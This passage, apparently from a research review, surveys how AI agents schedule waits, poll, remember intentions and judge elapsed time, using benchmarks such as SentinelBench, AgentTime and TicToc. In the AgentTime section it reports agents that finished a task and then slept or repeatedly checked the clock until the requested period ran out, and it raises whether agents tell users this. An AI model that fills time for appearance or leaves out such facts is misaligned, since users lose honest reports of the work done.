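*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which agents can wait for one another. An agent can mark a message as needing an answer before a particular piece of work continues. The system then creates a waiting record with the original request, the agent that must answer, what is still unanswered and the context needed to continue. An acknowledgement doesn't end the wait, because only a reply linked to the request counts. Other work continues in the meantime.

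Before AutoSwarm creates a required wait, it checks that the other agent can answer without the result of the paused work. Suppose a purchasing agent asks a budget agent to approve the bearing, but the budget agent can't approve anything until it has the finished order. Without the check, both would wait forever. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), which describes agents that sleep until a message arrives or another agent finishes, treats this kind of deadlock as worse than an ordinary endless loop because the agents involved lack the information to avoid it.

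AutoSwarm checks for circular waits when a wait begins, so one that forms later would probably last until the timeout. At the timeout, the system keeps the unanswered question and never treats the missing result as received. Depending on its settings, it either lets the agent continue with a note of what is missing or passes the problem to the agent's supervisor. The supervisor can ask for clarification, give the work to another agent or drop an outdated requirement.

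Li and colleagues tested AutoSwarm on 117 crafting puzzles with different components removed. Success fell from 74% to 62% without supervisors' reviews and to 70% without written specifications for each piece of work. They kept the waiting records in every version, so the case for those records still rests on the designers' reasoning.

### Scheduled and background work in commercial agents

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes several of these methods. A user can ask for a check at a fixed interval or let the model choose a delay between one minute and one hour after each check. Where the feature is available, the model can instead start a background script that passes new output back to it, so it doesn't need to poll. If the model is choosing its own delays and finishes a check without scheduling another or ending the loop, the program wakes it once more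 about 20 minutes later.

These checks run only while the program is open and idle. Recurring ones expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run but is too short for a ten-day delivery. The program doesn't make up for missed checks. When a user resumes a saved session, the program restores most scheduled tasks, but not self-paced loops, background scripts or one-time reminders whose time has passed. If the workshop's owner set a reminder for Thursday at 9:00, closed the session on Wednesday and resumed it on Thursday at noon, the program would not restore the reminder.

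Anthropic offers two other kinds of scheduled task. Desktop tasks run only while the desktop app is open and the computer is awake. Cloud tasks run even when the computer is off, and can also be started by an event on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but their scheduled runs must be at least an hour apart.

Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks*, the guide to a similar feature in the company's Cortex Code agent, gives a different rule for missed runs. When the user reopens the app, the app carries out the most recent missed run of each task and discards the older ones. This suits the delivery, because one look at the tracking page on Thursday replaces all the checks missed since Monday, but it would not suit a task that has to order fresh stock every day.

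Other companies give the agent a cloud computer that stays on after the user leaves. Hunt and colleagues list three such products from August and September 2026: Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. Hunt and colleagues object that customers then pay for the machine while the agent waits, and cite a report that about a hundred such agents cost one account over $1 million a month. That figure doesn't separate the cost of waiting from the cost of work, and Corvic has its own harness to promote.

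### Remembering at a time and remembering on an event

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later. They distinguish time-based intentions, such as taking a pill at 21:00, from event-based ones, such as passing on a message when a colleague comes in. The event can serve as a reminder, but someone with a time-based intention has to remember to check the clock.

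*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested both kinds in eight language models. The test is a simulated week of 80 steps, adapted from a board game that psychologists use. At each step the model has to choose an everyday activity and decide whether any earlier intention is due. It sees the time only if it requests it. Some events appear in the story, others only if the model opens a channel such as email or a shipment tracker.

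Without extra help, the models carried out 46% of the intentions that required checking the clock. They did better on events in the story but much worse on events in the other channels, and none of them caught the shipment event. The most important factor was therefore whether the cue appeared in the text the model was already reading. A scheduled wake-up or an event trigger puts the cue there, so the model no longer has to check for it.

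General reminders helped less. When the system reminded the models every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking the channels, they carried out 60% of the clock intentions and one in eight caught the shipment. But they also took more wrong actions, 489 in total instead of 199. Their average score, which counts both missed and mistaken actions, fell from 60.0% to 57.8%. It rose to 65.1% when the models could choose whether to have reminders.

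Keeping the goal in the context window doesn't ensure that a model will act on it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations in which, for example, a user puts a cello in the boot of a taxi and later mentions having arrived, and the model should remind them about the cello. GPT-4.1 gave the needed reminder in 73% of short conversations but only 51% of conversations of about 40,000 tokens. Leading models answered direct questions about the earlier fact almost perfectly, even at 100,000 tokens. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, gave 93% of the needed reminders in the longer conversations, but it often gave unnecessary ones too. In short conversations where the problem had already been solved, it correctly gave no reminder only 44% of the time. OpenAI has since released newer models than these two.

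A separate list of intentions improves results on PM-Bench. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) stored each intention as a trigger, an action and a status, and tracked the status with ordinary code. This raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9%. Zhao and Wu compare their result with the original test's average of 65.1% over eight models, the best of which, GPT-5.4, scored 79.1%. They have not yet tested the parts of their design separately.

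In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a similar system one at a time. When they deleted pending intentions at each new event, the scores of two Claude models fell by only about two points, a difference that two or three missed tasks could produce. When they replaced the evidence linked to each intention with the most recent observations, the smaller model's score fell by more than eight points and its false alarms more than doubled. Having the right details when deciding whether to act apparently mattered more than remembering that something was pending.

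In their last test, the system no longer removed one-time intentions after acting on them, and false alarms rose in both models. Bei and colleagues cite psychological research in which people made the same mistake, carrying out a finished intention a second time when a cue reminded them of it.

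## Experiments on waiting for an event

SentinelBench, which Microsoft Research released in June 2026, tests whether an agent can watch for an event, respond promptly and use few resources while it waits. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues kept the tasks the same but changed how the agents waited, and then how long they had to wait, which made it possible to separate the effect of the wait from the difficulty of the work.

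### The tasks and the scoring

The benchmark has ten imitation web applications, including an email client, a share-trading site and a music service, with ten tasks in each. While the agent works, a server plays back a script of events, such as new messages and price changes, normally over 10 minutes. The researchers chose the time of each awaited event at random between 10 seconds and 10 minutes, so the average wait is about five minutes.

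| Type | Tasks | Example | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 38 | Report when a code repository has at least 2,000 stars | It reports at any time after the event |
| Active | 42 | When a new song mentions "subway" in its lyrics, like it | The application's database ends in the right state |
| No-operation | 20 | The same for "tangerine", which no song ever mentions | It has sent no report when the simulation ends |

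The agent reports by opening a contact form, which ends the simulation. An agent that is still working when the script ends gets another 30 seconds. Without the no-operation tasks, an agent could pass every passive task by reporting just before the end, whatever had happened. But an agent that never reports anything passes all 20 no-operation tasks. Of the 46 to 48 tasks that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, passed, 19 or 20 were no-operation tasks.

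SentinelBench also measures reaction time and cost. Reaction time runs from the event to the agent's report, and the researchers calculate it only for tasks the agent passed. Cost is the price of the model's tokens at 15 May 2026 rates.

### Sleeping and watching for changes

All the agents used a web browser. In each round, the model received a screenshot and chose an action, such as clicking or typing. One version of the agent had a sleep tool, which paused it for as many seconds as the model chose. After each pause, the model had to check the page again to see whether the event had happened, so this is a form of polling.

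The other version had a tool called wait_for. The model gives it a condition in ordinary words, such as the arrival of a new email, and a time limit. The tool then works as follows:

1. It saves the text of the page.
2. Every second, it reads the page again and picks out the passages that differ from the saved text, ignoring any that it has already checked.
3. If it finds new changes, it sends them to the language model with the condition and asks whether they satisfy it. After the first "no", it waits at least 20 seconds before asking again, then at least 40, and after that at least a minute each time.
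4. If the answer is yes, the agent resumes. If the time limit passes first, the tool reloads the page and asks once more about all the changes.

The tool also reloads the page during the wait, first after three minutes and then at intervals that grow to eight minutes. An event could therefore go unnoticed for several minutes on a page that doesn't update by itself.

With wait_for, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 75 of the 100 tasks at a median cost of $0.23. With sleep, it passed 68 at $1.17. Most of the difference in cost came from how agents used the sleep tool. In the logs, they usually slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or didn't sleep at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with sleep and 6 with wait_for.

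The better tool depended on the type of task. With wait_for, GPT-5.4 passed five more no-operation tasks and six more passive ones, but four fewer active ones (21 against 25). It probably did worse on active tasks because wait_for watches only the open page, and in many of these tasks the agent has to open a conversation or a song to find out whether the event has happened. No agent had both tools, so it's unclear whether combining them would have worked better.

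The choice of tool hardly affected the two weaker models' success. GPT-4o passed 48 tasks with wait_for and 46 with sleep, and the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B passed 48 with wait_for and 49 with sleep. Their median costs were about twice as high with sleep.

### From 10 minutes to 40

The researchers then ran GPT-5.4 again with the script at a quarter of its normal speed. An event that had come after five minutes now came after 20. The agent had the same messages to read and the same buttons to click, so the slower script added waiting but left the required work almost unchanged.

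| GPT-5.4 | wait_for, 10 min | sleep, 10 min | wait_for, 40 min | sleep, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 75 | 68 | 69 | 56 |
| Median cost | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

Making the wait four times as long doubled the median cost with wait_for and quadrupled it with sleep. The most expensive task with sleep cost $31.15.

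In the 40-minute setting, most failures with sleep came from stopping too early. The same problem appeared in the 10-minute setting, where GPT-5.4 with sleep failed six of the 20 no-operation tasks. In one, the user wanted to be told when a colleague, Diana Miller, mentioned them in a chat. The agent opened the contact form to report that it had found no mention in the chats, instead of waiting for one. Agents with wait_for were slightly more likely to miss an event and keep waiting until time ran out.

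Frequent checks may cause early stopping, because each one gives the model another chance to end the task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each check. It has an 82% chance of getting through 20 checks and a 45% chance of getting through 80. The survival model would count this loss as part of the risk per resumption, although it looks like an effect of time. An agent that slept longer between checks would mostly avoid it.

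Agents also stop early when they are waiting for other agents. *Async-RBench* (2026) compared how nine agents performed when they received helpers' results all together and when they received each result as it arrived. The average success rate was 29.7% when the results came together and 26.0% when they came separately. The difference is small but probably not due to chance, because all nine agents did worse with separate delivery. In some runs, the main agent finished before using results it needed.

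In SentinelBench, the median reaction time was shorter with sleep than with the other tool, by 9 seconds in the short setting and 16 in the long one. These medians exclude every task in which the agent gave up before the event, so they cover different sets of tasks for the two tools. A 16-second difference matters little when an agent is waiting for a delivery, but it could matter a great deal when it is watching a share price.

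### How far the result goes

The difference in cost is convincingly large, but the difference in success is less certain. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues report one success rate for each condition, apparently from a single attempt at each task. Treating the two tools' results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 26 points for the 13-point gap at 40 minutes, and −5 to 19 points for the 7-point gap at 10 minutes. The fall from 75 to 69 with wait_for could also be chance, so the experiment can't provide an estimate of the risk per hour of waiting in the survival model.

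Repeated attempts would help, because agents don't always get the same result on the same task. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 scenarios seven times each in three versions of a test environment, with the same model. Two attempts at the same scenario gave different results about as often within one version as between versions.

Another limitation of SentinelBench is that the researchers drew the event times at random, so an agent could gain nothing by predicting them. Real events are often more regular. If a colleague never answers email at night, an agent has good reason to sleep until morning, but it would get no credit in SentinelBench for working this out.

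Most of the awaited conditions also last once they come true. An email stays in the inbox, so an agent that looks five minutes late still finds it. But if a share price falls below $500 for only a minute, an agent that checks late misses the drop. The researchers mention such brief events as a possible extension. Without them, the benchmark probably understates the harm from checking rarely.

Finally, 40 minutes is less than a hundredth of the three-day wait for the spare part. The agent's program and browser stay open throughout, so the test doesn't show whether an agent can resume after its harness has shut down, its login has expired or its computer has restarted.

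### Why polling grows expensive

Polling is expensive because the model usually rereads the whole history at every check. Suppose the first check reads B tokens of instructions and earlier work, and each check then adds c tokens, mainly a new view of the page and the model's response. The second check reads B + c tokens, the third reads B + 2c, and check number n reads B + (n − 1)c. Together, n checks read

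n·B + c·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the number of checks, but the second grows roughly with its square. The table uses a 40-minute wait, with B = 20,000 and c = 2,000. The average delay is half the interval between checks, because an event is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval.

| Interval | Checks | Tokens read | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 | 216,000 | 2.5 minutes |
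| 1 minute | 40 | 2.4 million | 30 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 240 | 62 million | 5 seconds |

Shortening the interval from five minutes to one minute uses about 2 million more tokens and reduces the delay by two minutes. Shortening it further to 10 seconds uses another 60 million tokens and reduces the delay by only 25 seconds. For these values of B and c, rereading earlier checks accounts for most of the total tokens after 21 checks.

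The formula assumes that the harness neither trims the history nor reuses earlier computation. On the last of the 240 checks, the agent would read 498,000 tokens, more than many context windows hold, so a real harness would probably have to shorten the history before then. If the harness reset the agent to its starting state before each check, the agent would read 4.8 million tokens in total over the 240 checks.

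Prompt caching also reduces the cost. A provider that caches prompts stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 240 checks would cost the same as 6.7 million tokens at the normal price. That is still about 31 times the cost of the eight checks without a cache.

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions that a model waiting for an eight-minute software test should sleep for about 270 seconds twice instead of 60 seconds eight times. Sleeping for 270 seconds would suit a cache that expires after five minutes, because the second check would come just before it expired.

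In SentinelBench, the median cost with sleep rose about fourfold when the wait became four times as long. The formula predicts a steeper rise if the agent checks at a fixed interval. With the values above, going from 20 checks to 80 would increase the tokens about tenfold. Giving up early, sleeping longer, caching or trimming would each have lowered the median.

The wait_for tool avoids most of this growth. When it queries the model about a change, it sends only the condition and the changed text. The agent's history grows only when the tool returns.

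An agent that has to poll can choose when to check. If it checks at regular intervals, it makes no use of what it knows about when the event is likely to happen. Doubling the gap after each unsuccessful check saves tokens, but makes the agent slowest to notice an event that comes after a long quiet period.

Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, trained a small statistical model to make this choice. They used PM-Bench's simulated weeks and limited how often the agent could check the clock and the other channels. A program with access to all of each practice week first worked out the best use of the limited checks. The model then learned to imitate those choices using only information the agent would have had at the time.

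Checking everything relevant would have taken about 209 checks a week. With limits as low as 10 checks, the trained model scored about two points higher than the best hand-written schedule. It could also match that schedule's score with 16 to 33% fewer checks. Planning ahead helped mainly when checks were scarce, because an agent with plenty of checks doesn't need to save any. A single program generated all the weeks, so the learned timing might not carry over to real mail or deliveries.

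### Guessing how long to sleep

Another approach is to predict how long the wait will last and check only once, at the end. *Learning to Wait* tested this with three simulated jobs on a computer cluster. On average, updating a program took 35 seconds, restarting a service 45, and adding machines to a database 55, with random variation around each average. The agent could either sleep for a chosen number of seconds or check the job, and a check showed only whether the job had finished.

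Each agent went through 12 episodes, with a record of its earlier sleeps and checks in the prompt. The researchers scored each episode as

N·exp((T_confirm − T_true)/T_true)

where N is the number of checks, T_true is when the job finished and T_confirm is when the agent found out. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score is 1.

Suppose a job takes 45 seconds. An agent that sleeps for 60 seconds and checks once scores 1 × exp(15/45), or 1.40. An agent that checks at 40 seconds and again at 46 scores 2 × exp(1/45), or 2.04. Lower scores are better, so the second agent does worse even though it finds out 14 seconds sooner that the job is done.

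A second check lowers this score as much as a delay of 69% of the job's length, because exp(0.69) is about 2. That delay is 31 seconds for the 45-second job and would be about 50 hours for the spare part's 72-hour delivery. Few workshop owners would accept a 50-hour delay to save one look at a tracking page. The score suits short jobs where each check uses a lot of resources better than it suits deliveries.

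The four models behaved differently:

- Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long sleeps and shortened them over the episodes, which improved their scores.
- GPT-5.1 chose fairly accurate times from the start and changed little.
- Qwen3-Next slept for 60 seconds every time.

Qwen3-Next's fixed 60-second sleep scored well because it was slightly longer than the slowest job's average of 55 seconds. She and colleagues describe that average as roughly the maximum. If each job took exactly its average time, this strategy would score 2.04, 1.40 and 1.10 on the three jobs, with a single check each time. The simulation limited the durations, which presumably helped, because otherwise about a third of the runs of the slowest job would have lasted more than a minute. Qwen3-Next slept for the same time regardless of the job or its own record, so its score is not evidence that it learned.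 An hour-long job would take 60 checks at this interval.

The improvement in Gemini and Claude is also weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt told every agent to start with a long, safe wait and, once a single check was enough, to try shortening it slightly, for example by 10 to 20%. An agent could produce the falling curve just by following this instruction.

The record in the prompt also left out how long each job had taken. If an agent slept for 60 seconds and found the job finished, the record showed only that the job had taken 60 seconds or less. In a longer run of 24 episodes, another model, Kimi K2, shortened its sleep for the service restart from 90 seconds to 45. It then concluded that the system had become faster, when only its own sleeps had become shorter, and chose 40 seconds. The job still took 45 seconds on average, so a 40-second sleep would be long enough only about a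 third of the time.

She and her colleagues also found that, in the short jobs, a model sometimes reasoned for so long that the job ended before it chose how long to sleep. *AgentTime* (2026) found that some agents also misjudge their own running time.

### Waits of hours

Microsoft Research had tried longer waits before it released the full SentinelBench. *Tell me when*, its October 2025 article, describes a mechanism called SentinelStep and an early version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios. SentinelStep estimates a suitable polling interval from the task and adjusts it during the wait. It saves the agent's state after the first check and restores it for each later check. This keeps the history short and should also preserve a starting value, such as the number of likes a post had when the wait began.

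When the event came after one hour, agents succeeded in 5.6% of tasks without SentinelStep and 33.3% with it. After two hours, the figures were 5.6% and 38.9%. These percentages match 1, 6 and 7 successes out of 18, so the rise from one hour to two with SentinelStep could be a single task. If those are the counts, agents succeeded 2 times out of 36 without SentinelStep and 13 out of 36 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Even with SentinelStep, agents failed most of the tasks. Comparing these results with GPT-5.4's 69% at 40 minutes doesn't show how much agents have improved since, because the tasks and the agents were different.

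Real waits make experiments slow, so other researchers use a simulated clock to skip them. *Gaia2* (2026) tests agents in simulated phone apps and includes tasks that depend on timing. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting passed 42.1% of all tasks but none of the timed ones. Among the models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet got meaningful scores on the timed tasks, which *Gaia2* attributes to their speed. These models are now old, but the result shows that a test can skip the wait and still penalise an agent for thinking too long after the event.

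Jung and colleagues built a clock that runs at normal speed while the agent is working and jumps ahead when nothing is happening. In their tests on *Gaia2*'s timed tasks, it shortened runs by up to a factor of 4.3 and still delivered every event on time. Such a clock makes month-long scenarios practical.

Some waits need constant attention, like watching the pressure gauge for eight hours. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) used 34 tasks in which an agent watches a computer's logs for problems. The agent could read new lines while it was still reasoning about earlier ones. It found problems about as accurately as an agent that alternated between reading and reasoning, and did so significantly faster. One model at first scored below 10% because it reasoned at length about unrelated matters and fell behind the logs. The researchers had to instruct it to limit its reasoning and consider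 only problems with resource use.

The longest waits in these experiments are 24 simulated hours, in the study by Hunt and colleagues. They also proposed a larger benchmark, WaitBench, which would keep the model fixed and compare harnesses. It would include late, early and repeated events, workers that fail during a job, and a simulated person who takes time to answer. So far they have tried three of its nine groups of tests, and only in small simulations with one model.

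Their records of real use show a failure that a test of waiting alone would miss. Agents at Corvic handed over 16 jobs to other agents, mostly to turn source files into finished documents, and waited for the results. Three of the workers failed, one of them at its first request to the model. The system still marked their jobs as done, because it did this whenever a worker stopped for any reason. An agent waiting for one of those jobs would have woken on time but been told that the failed job was done.

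## Experiments on agents' sense of elapsed time

An agent that has to decide how long to sleep, or whether a job will fit into a wait, needs to know roughly how long its own work takes. After the wait, it also has to judge which of its information is out of date. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly with agents that work without a break.

### What a model can know about its own speed

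A language model's training data covers much about how long tasks take people, and the harness can give it the current time. But Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that the model has no access to its own speed or to the time it has already spent on a response. With the same prompt, generating 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through a provider's service and 20 seconds on a home computer.

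Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 short tasks would take them, then timed the work. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The other two, both small open models, usually guessed too low, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the actual times. The paper's headline figure, a four- to sevenfold overestimate, therefore applies only to the two OpenAI models.

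Another test used 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that looked harder generally finished sooner. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two pairs, and guessing would do that badly or worse about 3% of the time. Garikaparthi concludes that the model judges duration by apparent difficulty. The evidence is fairly weak, because the other three models scored close to chance and the two tasks' times differed by less than a second in four of the pairs.

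Models estimated durations no more accurately after finishing a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that had taken 8, but half a minute or less for multi-step jobs that had run for about 10 minutes. Feedback helped somewhat. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 that it had overestimated one task by a factor of 4.2, its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3, although the tasks before and after the feedback differed.

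### Working for a requested time

The models in Garikaparthi's tests are now old and had to estimate their times without a clock. *AgentTime*, from October 2026, tested newer agents that could check the time. It covers three skills: working for a requested time, forecasting how long a task will take, and estimating afterwards how long it took. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include exam questions, programming, office work on a computer and machine-learning research.

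To test the first skill, the researchers instructed agents to work on each task for a full period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with a different period each time. The periods usually increased by a factor of four, as in 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. A timer outside the agent's environment measured the actual running time.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical deviation | Within-task slope | Increase in runtime when the request is 16 times as long |
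|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 times | 0.24 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 times | 0.58 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 times | 0.90 | 12.1 times |

The typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factors by which the runs' lengths differed from the requested times. If the request is 60 minutes, runs of 30 and 120 minutes are both off by a factor of 2, so early and late runs don't cancel out.

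The slope shows how strongly an agent's running time responds to the requested time. Running time grows roughly as the requested time raised to the power of the slope. Suppose an agent works for 5 minutes when asked to work for 5. If it is asked to spend 80 minutes on the same task, it works for 80 minutes at a slope of 1, 20 minutes at a slope of 0.5, and 5 minutes at a slope of 0. Running times have to be compared within the same task because the researchers requested longer times for harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Comparing across tasks would make Fable's slope look much better, at 0.59.

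Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after less than a third of the requested time. The requested time affected it much more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes. Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on the shortest requests.

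Since Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks with requests of up to 80 minutes. Astra's slope was higher than Fable's by 0.71 when both ran in Claude Code and by 0.69 when both ran in Codex. Changing the harness moved either model's slope by only about 0.15, so most of the difference comes from the model. The swapped runs also went through another provider, which may explain part of the harness effect.

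Some of Fable's overruns happened because it started counting late. On a chemistry question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It then counted the 75 seconds from that check and answered after 15 minutes in total.

Each agent attempted each task once per request, and the researchers tried one wording of the instruction. Only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. In nearly all runs, the agent worked in one continuous session, so the experiment did little to test whether an agent could return to a task after three days.

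### Sleeping until the time is up

A run can end on time even if the agent stopped working long before. The researchers classified the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them (9%), the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may have been useful.

Astra slept in 14 of the 158 runs (9%), but this understates how often it slept when it could. The 158 runs include exam questions, for which the agent's only tool was a clock, so it presumably couldn't run a sleep command. All 14 runs with sleep were among the 49 on-time runs on agentic tasks, or 29% of them. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time agentic runs, and Fable in none of its 4. These samples are small and come mostly from three of the benchmarks.

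Agents also filled the time in other ways. On one science question, Fable had the answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

The test itself encourages this. An agent that finishes its answer with 15 minutes left can't stop without disobeying the instruction to work for the full period. Scores were the same for the shortest and longest requested times on nearly two-thirds of tasks, and were higher for the longest on only about a quarter. But stopping early sometimes hurt the score. Fable scored 36% on one computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

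Running time is therefore a poor measure of an agent's horizon. Astra spent 1.4, 5.2 and 20.2 minutes on the same science question because it was asked to spend 1.25, 5 and 20. METR's measure is based on how long humans take, so the question has the same length in all three runs. Running time also varies between agents that get similar results. In an early *AgentTime* study, Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average to rebuild a program and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, but their programs passed 65% and 61% of the hidden tests.

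Whether sleeping is a mistake depends on what the user asked for. If the workshop's owner asks an agent to report when the spare part arrives, the agent should set an event trigger and sleep, because frequent checks mostly add to the cost, as in SentinelBench. But if the owner asks for three hours of work on improving the maintenance schedule, an agent that finishes a draft after 40 minutes and sleeps for the remaining 140 has let the time pass without doing the work the owner asked for.

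Both logs would contain a sleep command. The sleep before the delivery is waiting time, but the sleep after the draft is idleness if the schedule could still be better. *AgentTime* makes this distinction by counting an agent as working if a job that the task needed was running near the end. If nothing is left to improve, the agent should stop and tell the owner. *AgentTime* leaves for future work the question of whether agents tell users that they finished early or spent time waiting.

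### Forecasts and estimates afterwards

Astra was good at keeping to a requested time but not at forecasting how long a task would take. The researchers asked each agent how long each task would take it, then timed the same tasks in separate runs with no requested period. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, compared with 2.6 for Fable and 3.8 for Sol. Most forecasts were too high, including 83% of Sol's. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

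An average forecast can also look accurate by chance. In the early study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to forecast around an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus 4.8's forecasts seemed accurate only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. The newer agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to their actual running times, so these agents at least distinguished long tasks from short ones.

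Overestimates would matter little for the spare part, which needs only half an hour of work, but they could matter when an agent decides what to do during a wait. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average. An agent with the same bias would forecast 18 hours for a six-hour job, so it might wrongly decide that the job doesn't fit into a ten-hour training run and sit idle instead.

After runs of 23 tasks had finished, the researchers asked each agent how long its run had taken. With the normal session record, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's error rose to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions, and without those questions all three agents were within a factor of 2.

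The agents therefore got their sense of time mainly from the text of their records, which contained file dates, test reports with running times and similar clues. The number of entries in a record is also a fair guide to how long an agent has worked. In a preliminary study, it correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code but only 0.52 in Codex.

An agent that sleeps for three days may add only one entry to its record, so after a long wait it can't judge elapsed time from the number of entries. The earlier post *your agents are not time aware* examined logs from AI Village, a project in which several agents work together on computers. Agents tracked their working time accurately when timestamps were present, but the gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled across 6,070 pauses in which they chose to stay idle. Agents also copied one another's estimates. One agent put a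 74-minute job at "80+ minutes", a second confirmed this within 25 seconds, and a third repeated it. A harness can prevent such errors by recording when each wait starts and ends.

### Old information after a gap

Even an agent with an accurate record of the wait must decide what to check again. Cheng and colleagues tested this decision with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations based on 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, for example to look up hotel rooms. After a gap, the user asks a related question, and the agent must either answer from the old result or call the tool again.

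The researchers gave each conversation three different time gaps, whose lengths depended on the scenario. The typical gaps were 3 minutes, 3 hours and 3 days for hotel rooms; 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours for stock markets; and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months for regulations. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed.

The score is the average of two percentages: how often the agent called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. If an agent calls the tool in 80% of the cases where people wanted a new check and refrains in 40% of those where they didn't, it scores (80 + 40)/2, or 60%. An agent that always calls the tool scores 50%, the same as one that guesses.

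The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a new check, but only slightly improved the models' ability to recognise old information.

When the researchers added the elapsed time itself, such as "2 minutes passed", most models did not improve and the rest gained at most 4 points, so subtracting one time from another was not the models' main difficulty. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps were of similar length. They may have used the number of messages to judge how old information was. If so, they would be most likely to trust old information after a long sleep in a short conversation, as in the spare-part task.

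A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but barely helped most other models. Cheng and colleagues then trained five small open models on pairs of preferred and rejected decisions, and all five improved greatly on 26 scenarios not used in training. The weakness is therefore at least partly due to training, and TicToc's scores for these older models may not describe the newest ones. The scores also measure agreement with people's preferences, not whether the old information had changed.

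*ChronoState* reports a similar finding for simpler decisions, such as whether to keep waiting for a background job or collect its result. An untrained model with 3 billion parameters chose correctly in 37% of cases, whether or not the prompt included the elapsed time. After training on examples that included the time, it reached 98.9%. Ordinary code that applied the same rules got every case right, so a harness should handle such fixed checks itself.

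### Knowing the date and acting on it

A clock tool gives an agent the time, but the agent must still judge what has changed. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately with five models. In one conversation, a user books a health check for 6 May and saves notes on how to prepare. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening, and the record doesn't show whether they went to the health check.

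Four of the five models answered nearly every direct question about dates correctly, and they usually checked the clock. But in 42 of the 92 responses where a model had checked the clock after the appointment date, it still treated the appointment as upcoming. In 116 of 346 responses across several versions of the test, the model reasoned that the date had passed and then advised the user to prepare anyway. Some of these responses repeated an old note to rest tonight and continue tomorrow, as if "tomorrow" still meant the same day.

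Two models produced nearly all of these contradictions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced them in 58 of 87 responses, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84, so not all models fail this way. Longer gaps did not make the mistake less likely. When the researchers put a clock reading into the conversation themselves, outdated advice rose from 18 of 93 responses after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

The most effective remedy was to state how the two dates were related. When the researchers added a note that the appointment date had passed, the number of responses treating the appointment as upcoming fell from 73 to 0 across 123 matched cases. But 54% of the responses with the note used words suggesting that the appointment had taken place. Some of these were hedged, but nothing in the record indicated that the user had gone.

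A harness could apply the same remedy to the spare part. If it wakes the agent on Friday, its wake-up message should include two facts: the delivery date was yesterday, and no delivery notice has arrived. The agent then has less reason to keep waiting for Thursday or to assume the part came. This also matters in simulated businesses, where agents have made mistakes about delivery dates. Saved notes should use full dates, since "tomorrow" changes meaning overnight and "Thursday" becomes ambiguous after a week.

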